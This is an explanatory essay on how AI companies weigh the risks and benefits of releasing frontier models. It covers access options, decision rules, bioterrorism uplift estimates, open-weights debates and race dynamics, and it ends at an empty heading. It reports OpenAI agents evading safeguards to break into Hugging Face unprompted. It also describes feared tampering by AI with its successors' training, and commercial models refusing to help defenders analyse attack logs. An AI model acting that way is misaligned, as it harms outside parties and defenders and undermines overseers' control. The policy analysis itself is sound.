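# Weighing the risks and benefits of releasing a frontier AI model when companies are racing

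## What is decided when a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest existing level of capability. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and with the right tools it can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train these models. Releasing a model means giving people outside the company access to it, and each time a company finishes a new model, it has to decide who, if anyone, should get that access.

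The judgement is difficult because the same ability often serves both good and bad ends. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released to the public, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Engineers can use such a model to repair the flaws, but attackers can use it to break in through them.

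Risk managers usually expect a company to estimate a model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and release the model only if they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the same sequence. For frontier models, the estimate is unreliable because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose tool. Besides withholding the model, a company can choose among several ways of releasing it, which carry quite different risks.

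### The options, from stopping to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) builds on that work and argues that public debate often presents a false dichotomy between open and closed. For a company with a new frontier model, the choice comes down to five options.

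| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train further | Nobody gets a more capable model | The decision itself, since training can resume, but not the lost time |
| Use only inside the company | Employees, and AI agents that work for them | Access, but not what the model has already helped to build |
| Restricted access | A chosen group, such as vetted organisations that defend computer networks | Access, user by user, but not what those users have already done or learned |
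| General access | Any customer, through an app or a programming interface | Access, but not the answers that people already hold |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing |

Stopping has risks too, though it is in one sense the easiest option to reverse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, some patients will die during any delay, and resuming the work later will not help them.

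Using a model inside the company is also less safe than it sounds. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) describes internal use as a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI, and finds its governance largely absent. A public release at least exposes a model to scrutiny, because users notice problems and complain, and companies often respond. Internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, yet it shapes the next model because companies use today's systems to build tomorrow's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists as a threat that AI systems working inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe, and switching the model off later would not undo the tampering.

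With restricted access, the company picks its users. In plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed to check how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial the intended use is, and then to adjust the filters for that partner. General access drops this vetting, but it also comes in grades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between customers who can only type into an app, those who can build the model into their own software, and those who can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on material of their choice. In all of these cases, the model stays on computers that the company controls. Researchers call this structured access, and according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor what happens and revoke access.

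A developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or recall it, and can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. There are still good reasons to release weights. Solaiman describes a tension between mitigating risks and concentrating power, and power would clearly be concentrated if three or four companies held every capable model. Seger and colleagues nonetheless advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release and gated access as ways to keep many of the benefits.

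The order of the steps therefore matters. A company can begin with restricted access, monitor the model for two months, move to general access, and restrict access again if something goes wrong. It cannot take back weights that have been published or stolen, so protecting them from theft is part of the release decision even if the company does not intend to publish them.

A company may also have to decide about the same model more than once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a new assessment if the company significantly changes a released model, such as by letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, and the old assessment no longer fits.

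### The vocabulary of risk and benefit

Choosing among these options means comparing outcomes that differ both in how likely they are and in how much they matter. The standard tool is *expected value*: multiply the probability of each outcome by its size, count good outcomes as positive and bad ones as negative, and add up the results. In symbols, with outcomes numbered 1 to n,

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

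where each p is a probability, each v is a value, and the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that general access to some model has a 99.9% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 units and a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs 5,000. The expected value is 9.99 − 5, or 4.99. If the chance of disaster is 0.3% instead, the expected value is 9.97 − 15, or −5.03.

In this invented example, changing the risk of catastrophe by two in a thousand turned a good decision into a bad one, and nobody can measure that risk so precisely in practice. In explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that tests often could not establish even whether a model had reached a given level of dangerous ability.

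A positive expected value is not enough to justify a release either. The release should also be better than the best alternative, and releasing nothing is seldom the only alternative. Suppose that restricted access to the same model would bring a benefit of only 6 units, with a 0.01% chance of the same disaster. Its expected value would be about 5.5, which is higher than the 4.99 for general access.

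*Severe harm* is harm on the scale of mass casualties or of damage to a society's basic systems. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An engineered epidemic would qualify, but a fraud that ruins one family would not.

*Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with using only the other available tools. If an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 5% of the time when also using the model, the uplift is three percentage points.

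*Safeguards* are measures that lower the chance of harm from a capable model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with growing dangerous pathogens. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, such as the chance that a determined user gets that help despite the filter.

The last pair of terms causes the most trouble. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk that a model or an industry poses, while *marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. If the chance of some catastrophe this year is 1% without frontier models, 3% with the models already on the market, and 3.2% after a new one is released, then the industry poses an absolute risk of 2.2 percentage points and the new release has a marginal risk of 0.2 points. If no rival had released anything, the same model might have raised the chance from 1% to 2.5%, a marginal risk of 1.5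 points, because the baseline would have been lower.

A figure for marginal risk is hard to interpret without its baseline, and companies use different ones. OpenAI judges help with biological weapons against the tools that people had in 2021. For one of its thresholds on such weapons, Anthropic compares with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. However, Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. Unlike the first two baselines, which are fixed, this one rises whenever a competitor releases a dangerous system, which makes the next release look safer by comparison.

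### Rivals and bystanders

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each company to move faster, or take more risk, because its rivals may get there first. Suppose two companies have equally good models and both want two more months for testing. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, the other signs up the customers and attracts the investors. Each company can see this, so both may release immediately, even though both would have preferred the delay. Axios likened the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

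Customers are one source of pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists two others: Anthropic's and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public (though OpenAI had postponed its sale beyond 2026), and a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

Many of the people with most at stake have no part in the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision; at OpenAI, the leadership decides on the advice of an internal group. Customers choose to use the product, but if an attacker uses a model to help encrypt a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients are harmed without having had a choice. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. People who would be saved by a new drug that a model helps develop also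 have no say in whether its release is delayed.

An incident in 2026 showed that AI models can harm outsiders even when no customer misuses them. OpenAI's AI agents got around their safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei notes that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, no one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about what a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do. In a letter that the California Senate publicised that September, three state lawmakers called the behaviour a warning shot and argued that much of society's digital infrastructure was at risk.

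Racing makes the externality worse. A company that delays a release bears the full loss of sales, but it takes harm to bystanders into account only as far as law, reputation or conscience makes it do so. A decision that serves the company well can therefore still be bad for everyone else.

### From thresholds to a call for slower progress

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind. It centered on if-then commitments tied to *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could give serious help with making a biological weapon, the company would have to put stricter protections in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that had followed Anthropic's lead by early 2026.

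These early policies did not require companies to weigh benefits. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. While models were weak, a company could meet such a standard by showing that its model lacked the dangerous ability. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that the limitations of its models had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, and that this would soon change.

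On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. It could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risks from its models were low, but it had no strong argument that they were high either. It also doubted that one company could keep the strictest commitments while its rivals went ahead. The new policy calls for regular public reports containing a *risk-benefit determination*, the company's conclusion on whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Williams and Freund point out that at the same time Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

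In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei calls this *pacing*, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting training altogether.

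Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and so is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. If he is right, a company weighing a release is partly judging its own future conduct, while its rivals press it to hurry. This raises the questions of what a sound analysis of a release's risks and benefits looks like, and whether the analysis can stay sound when the company doing it is in a race.

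## What should an analysis of a release's risks and benefits contain?

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years of work on AI alignment, urged outsiders to develop frameworks for this kind of analysis. If nobody does, he warned, everyone will be stuck with whatever the companies put together to justify decisions they already want to make. Some regulatory frameworks, such as the European Commission's, require companies to explain why they went ahead with a release, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes. But a company can explain one decision without ever comparing it with the alternatives. A full comparison takes nine steps:

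1. List the options, and state the baseline against which to measure them.
2. Name the ways in which severe harm could come about.
3. Estimate how likely and how large each of those harms is, without safeguards and then with them.
4. Estimate the ordinary harms, such as fraud.
5. Estimate the benefits to users, to defenders, to safety research and to public knowledge.
6. Say who gains and who bears the risk.
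7. Count the cost of delay, and the value of keeping an option that the company can reverse.
8. State how uncertain all of these estimates are.
9. Apply a decision rule that the company wrote down beforehand.

The order matters most for the first and last steps. A company that lists its options after seeing the risk estimates, or picks its decision rule after seeing the totals, can reach almost any answer it likes. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* correctly puts the options first. Before evaluating a frontier model, the company outlines the planned deployment, from internal use to open release, along with the intended uses and anticipated benefits.

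The simplest baseline is a world in which the company locks the finished model away. The industry has not settled on this or any other baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls the choice an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A baseline that includes rivals' models raises further problems.

### A worked example

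Suppose a company has finished a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and must decide what to do with it for the next three months. It measures benefits and harms in units of 100 million dollars and counts ten lives as one unit. Severe harm would count as 1,000 units, which is 100 billion dollars or 10,000 lives. All the numbers are invented.

General release would bring 8 units of benefit to users and 1 to defenders. Fraud, petty hacking and other ordinary harms would subtract 1 unit, and a 0.5% chance of severe harm would subtract another 5 in expectation. Restricted access would reach far fewer users, so their benefits would fall to 2, but defenders would gain more because they could repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. If the company only used the model internally, outsiders would get nothing from it during the three months, but someone could still steal the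 model, and it could still misbehave.

| Option | User benefits | Defensive benefits | Ordinary harms | Chance of severe harm | Net | Net if that chance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | −2 |
| Restricted access | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Internal use only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05% | −0.5 | −1 |

General release would do more good than harm, with 9 units of benefit and 6 of harm. It is still the wrong choice on these numbers, because restricted access would leave the world 0.4 units better off than general release would. Internal use would do more harm than good. If the only other option were to lock the model away, which scores zero, the company should lock it away.

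The lead of 0.4 units is fragile. If the chance of severe harm under general release were 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the net would be 3.5 and general release would come out ahead. No company can tell 0.45% from 0.5%, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. The last column is more informative because it shows that doubling the chance of severe harm makes general release a net loss but lowers the net for restricted access by only half a unit.

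### Where the risk figures come from

A figure like 0.5% means little unless the company can say who would cause the harm, and how. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunists who use whatever is freely available. The same safeguard can be useless against the first group and effective against the second. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model's weights are open, one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else, including opportunists, to download.

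For each route to harm, the analyst then needs a chain of estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built one for a narrow case, an epidemic that a single terrorist or a very small group starts on purpose. The estimates cover how many people have the relevant education, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti then assumed that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning the attack. Without further safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000.

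Safeguards can remove most of such an increase, according to the 46 experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were also in place. The first set kept the weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer forbidden requests. The second legally required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI company controls only the first set, so it should not lower its risk estimate to account for the second where no such law exists.

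Expert judgement of this kind can be badly wrong, as a trial with 153 novices showed. The nonprofit Active Site gave all of them a laboratory and internet access for eight weeks, and gave some of them AI models from mid-2025 as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

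Tests on a computer suggest the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Answering hard biology questions and keeping cells alive in a dish are different skills, so an analysis that measures only the first will probably overstate the risk. But the laboratory study tested models from mid-2025, and a company cannot assume its result applies to a model a year and a half newer.

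A company releasing open weights has to estimate what an attacker could turn the model into, since Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. OpenAI tried this in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. The resulting model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level for biological risk.

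Ordinary harms are easier to estimate because they happen often enough to count. A company that runs the model on its own computers can look for fraud and phishing in its records and use the first month's figures to correct its forecast for the second. If it publishes the weights, it has no such records of how other people use their copies. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models.

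### Where the benefit figures come from

An analysis should measure benefits the same way it measures uplift to attackers, by what the model adds to the tools people already have. A lawyer who switches from a recent model to a slightly better one gains only the difference between the two, however much she depends on AI.

The best-documented benefit to defenders comes from restricted access. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, according to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They argue that the order of access matters because an attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. If both sides receive the same model on the same day, both speed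 up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. In their game-theoretic model, giving defenders a head start works better than either immediate release or withholding. The capability figures used in that model are uncertain because a panel of language models supplied them, but the argument about the number of steps does not depend on them.

A head start is worth something only if defenders use it in time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical chosen defender has protection in place before the adversary gets a comparable tool elsewhere and before the public release:

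P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate per year at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate per year at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries a little over a year (λ = 0.95). A three-month head start then works about 42% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, even a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. The company in the worked example, which credits restricted access with 2 units of defensive benefit, should therefore be able to show how fast its partners ship repairs.

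Safeguards can also reduce a release's benefits. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, its staff first tried commercial models, which refused to process the real attack commands in the logs. Commey recounts that the team finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. An analysis of a filter should count the defenders it blocks as well as the attackers it stops.

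Benefits to research and public knowledge are the hardest to quantify. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, and that outsiders with access can check a developer's claims. Such benefits are real, but a company can estimate them as high as it likes because there is no market price or count to check the estimate against.

A total also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. In the example, customers and the company share most of the 8 units of user benefit, while the 5 units of expected severe harm fall largely on people who never chose to use the model. Commey observes that the company's own interest can distort the choice in either direction. Controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and open release can establish a technical standard while third parties bear the harm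 from misuse. The analysis should therefore list the company's profit separately, so readers can see how much of the case depends on it.

### Delay, reversibility and the decision rule

If the company chooses restricted access over general release for three months, users lose 6 units of benefit. In return, the restriction lowers the risk now and gives the company a chance to learn something before it commits itself further.

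The second can be worth a lot. Suppose the 0.5% in the example is an average of two equally likely possibilities: the true chance of severe harm per quarter under general release is either 0.1% or 0.9%, and the company doesn't yet know which. General release is then worth 7 units a quarter in the first case and −1 in the second. If three months of restricted access reveal the true chance, the company can open the model to everyone if it is 0.1% and keep it restricted if it is 0.9%. The second quarter is then worth 7 or 3.4 units, an average of 5.2. Adding the 3.4 units from the first quarter gives 8.6 for the half-year. Publishing the weights on the first day would be worth only 6 over the same period, even if open weights were no riskier per quarter than general release, because the company could not restrict access after learning that the chance was 0.9%.

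The weak point in this calculation is how much the restricted period would reveal, because a company may learn little about what criminals would do from three months with vetted partners. The company should say beforehand which findings would change its decision. Otherwise, the restricted period is just a delay. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more broadly through a programming interface, and released the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations.

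Showing which assumptions change the answer is more helpful than the usual practice of stating uncertainty as ranges. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and in 32.3% when Commey widened them, though the evidence about the world was the same.

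A rule that judges each release separately can also miss risk that accumulates across releases. A company might make eight releases in two years, and if each carries an independent 0.5% chance of severe harm, the chance that at least one causes such harm is 3.9%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the accumulated risk should change the threshold for the next release.

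The example used the simplest rule, which is to choose the option with the highest net benefit. Other rules give extra weight to catastrophe, and people disagree about how much. A company should publish its rule before it has the results, along with the events that would lead it to reconsider its decision. Commey suggests several such events, including a sharp fall in the cost of running models and a failure to deploy the repairs that justified a head start.

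### Greenblatt's estimate for open weights

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attempted a quantitative analysis of this kind. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make mass-casualty weapons, especially biological ones. Greenblatt expected other companies to reach that level soon, and asked whether it would be bad for some of them to publish their models' weights.

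Greenblatt estimated that open weights at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than a world in which nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he takes to have killed around 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying those two figures gives a little over 30,000 deaths, so the rest must come from a larger rise in the probability or from pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

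Valuing each life at 1 to 10 million dollars puts the damage at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. Greenblatt doubted that open weights could provide ordinary benefits that much larger than those of the same model in closed form. If the analysis stopped there, publishing the weights would be wrong.

Greenblatt also considers the risk of AI takeover. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take over from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. Open weights could lower those figures a little, because safety researchers outside the companies could retrain models freely and study their internals, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. Greenblatt concluded that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths the releases could cause. But he declined to campaign for such releases, which he described as "a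 large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also advised people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against the releases. In his view, a company that released a model without the approval of a legitimate and impartial third party would be acting unilaterally and aggressively.

The conclusion depends heavily on how large the later risk is. With about eight billion people alive, 20% means 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths by lowering that total by one part in 16,000. Someone who puts the expected share at 0.02% would need them to lower it by one part in 16, which is very hard to believe. The direction of the effect matters just as much. If open weights raised the later risk by one part in 16,000, perhaps because they help more developers build powerful systems, they would add another 100,000 expected deaths instead of offsetting the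 first 100,000. Greenblatt acknowledged that effect and judged it smaller than the benefit, but he did not give a full justification.

Several of his other premises are open to challenge. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with small ones, which would reduce the benefit. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit would be much lower if companies gave outside researchers better access. His estimate of deaths is about eight times Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths. But Righetti's covers only lone attackers, and the ranges are so wide that the two estimates hardly conflict. The Active Site trial casts some doubt on his premise that several companies already had, or would soon have, models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt also limited his conclusion to models at one level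 of ability. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could speed up AI research by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help.

The blogger Scott Alexander also ended up neutral on open weights, but for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argues that the first small AI-assisted attacks would frighten governments into acting before large ones became possible. He acknowledges that the main weakness of this argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI advances so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on such a warning, but unlike Alexander's, it does depend on the benefit to safety.

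### How wide a margin?

Saunders argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, he writes, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the analyst is confident that the estimate isn't off by a factor of ten. He also asks for risks and benefits to be analysed with equal rigour and for independent parties to review the analysis. He ranks evidence for safety from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". He places near the bottom a case where developers have seen a model behave dangerously and suppressed that particular behaviour without understanding its cause.

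The margin guards against errors in the estimates. In the worked example, the benefits of general release are 1.5 times the estimated costs, so the decision turns bad only if the true costs are more than 1.5 times the estimate. For restricted access the ratio is 4 to 0.6, so the true costs could be more than six times the estimate before the decision turned bad. Since Righetti's 90% range spans a factor of about 250, it is hard to argue against requiring some margin.

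But a margin of ten would rule out restricted access too. The company would have to withhold the model entirely and forgo 3.4 units every three months, or 34 lives at ten lives per unit. Those deaths would be as real as deaths from an attack, although nobody would trace them to the company. One critic of the principle replied that most honest and responsible actors who followed it would never take any action that imposes large harms, but conceded that such a crippling rule might still be a good one.

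The ratio also depends on how benefits and harms are counted. Defenders benefit mostly from attacks being prevented, so the 2 units of defensive benefit could be counted as a reduction in harm instead. The harm from restricted access would then fall from 0.6 to −1.4, and restricted access would pass any margin, though nothing about the release has changed. A large ratio can also be misleading. If open weights lowered Greenblatt's later risk by one part in a thousand, they would save sixteen times as many lives as they took. That would easily pass Saunders's tenfold margin but fail his demand for equal rigour, because nobody has measured the reduction.

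In discussion afterwards, Saunders called the margin "sort of a crutch" and suggested that a company should instead be 95% confident that a release does more good than harm, after allowing for its own bias. This test works better because it addresses the uncertainty directly and gives the same answer however the company sorts effects into benefits and harms. In the example, general release fails the test if the true chance of severe harm is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, because it would then have an even chance of doing more harm than good in expectation. Restricted access passes if the company can be 95% confident that the chance of severe harm is below 0.39%, which is nearly eight times its own estimate.

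## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against large benefits?

Even a company that knew every probability would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe a given benefit justifies. People use different rules for this, which can lead to different release decisions.

### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A second is to set a ceiling, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and forbid anything above it, however large the benefits. British safety regulators use a third, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires anyone who creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This rule favours safety, because a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory.

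Suppose a company can release a model with basic, stronger or very strict safeguards. Stricter safeguards cost more and turn away more legitimate users, so they reduce the benefit as well as the risk. The numbers are again invented, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 units.

| Option | Benefit after the cost of safeguards | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
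| Basic safeguards | 100 | 0.4% | 40 | 60 |
| Stronger safeguards | 70 | 0.2% | 20 | 50 |
| Very strict safeguards | 20 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that maximises expected value releases the model with basic safeguards, for an expected net benefit of 60 units. A company that caps the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% has to use the very strict safeguards, although they leave the world 50 units worse off in expectation.

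Under ALARP, the answer depends on how far the cost of a safeguard must exceed the loss it prevents to be "grossly" disproportionate. If the cost must be more than twice the loss prevented, the company must move from basic to stronger safeguards, because they would cost an extra 30 units and remove 20 units of expected loss. It may stop there, because the very strict safeguards would cost another 50 units and remove only 10 more units of expected loss.

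So three companies with the same facts but different rules would release the model in three different ways. Each rule also contains a number that someone has to choose. If a catastrophe counted as 20,000 units instead of 10,000, stronger safeguards would have the highest expected value too. If "grossly" meant more than ten times, ALARP would rule out even the strictest release, since withholding the model would give up the last 20 units of benefit to remove the last 10 units of expected loss.

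Expected value is hardest to trust when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether it is valid to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Some estimates of how many people could live in the future are so large that even a one in 10³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. If expected deaths were decisive, nobody could justify crossing a street, because even that has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster.

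A ceiling avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what it covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, and proposed calling such a personal limit one's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. A ceiling therefore has to cover a whole period and a whole industry, so someone has to divide it among the companies.

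ALARP has the opposite fault, because a company can comply while leaving a large risk in place if every safeguard is very expensive. British regulators deal with this by also setting an upper limit, above which they normally refuse to accept a risk. That combination suits frontier models better than any single rule, because the limit caps the total risk and companies below it must still make the reductions that are worth their cost.

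### What faster growth is worth

Any rule that counts benefits needs a way to compare them with the loss of everyone's life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built a model for this in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the model, society can adopt an advanced AI that makes the economy grow much faster, but adopting it carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Adopting it is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × U(g_ai, m_ai) > U(g₀, m₀)

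Here δ is the chance that the AI kills everyone, so 1 − δ is the chance of survival. U is the total utility, or wellbeing, of the population over time, with later years counting for less and death counting as zero. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and m is the yearly death rate from ordinary causes. The label "ai" marks the values with AI, and 0 marks the values without it. Rearranging gives the highest risk worth taking:

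δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_ai, m_ai)

The result depends mostly on how much people gain from consuming more. Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of a person who consumes an amount c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, six times the roughly $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

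If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. A person today has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The person can therefore gain at most 1 from getting richer but would lose 6 by dying. If γ is close to 1, there is almost no such limit, because each doubling adds nearly as much as the one before. The tolerable risk therefore falls sharply as γ rises.

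Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and that 1% of people die each year in both cases. With γ at 2, total utility per person is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. He also calculated the highest acceptable risk for an AI that delivers unlimited consumption at once, and for one that both speeds up growth and halves the death rate.

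| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a slightly larger risk than 10% growth does. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger one, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are gains of the same kind. A person who is less likely to die from cancer can accept a larger chance of dying from AI and still be better off. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medical benefits.

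These figures apply to the choice between adopting a whole technology and doing without it forever. A single release offers much less. In the same formula, with γ at 2, a model that permanently raised growth from 2% to 2.1% would justify a risk of about 0.19%. Releasing that model now rather than three months later would gain only three months of slightly faster growth, which would justify an extra risk of about one in 50,000.

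The model is also very sensitive to the size of the danger. In a simpler version, society decides how many years to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a constant yearly chance of extinction. With γ at 1, the best choice if that chance is 1% is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction and becoming 55 times richer, but if the yearly chance is 2%, the best choice is not to run it at all.

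### What lowering the risk is worth

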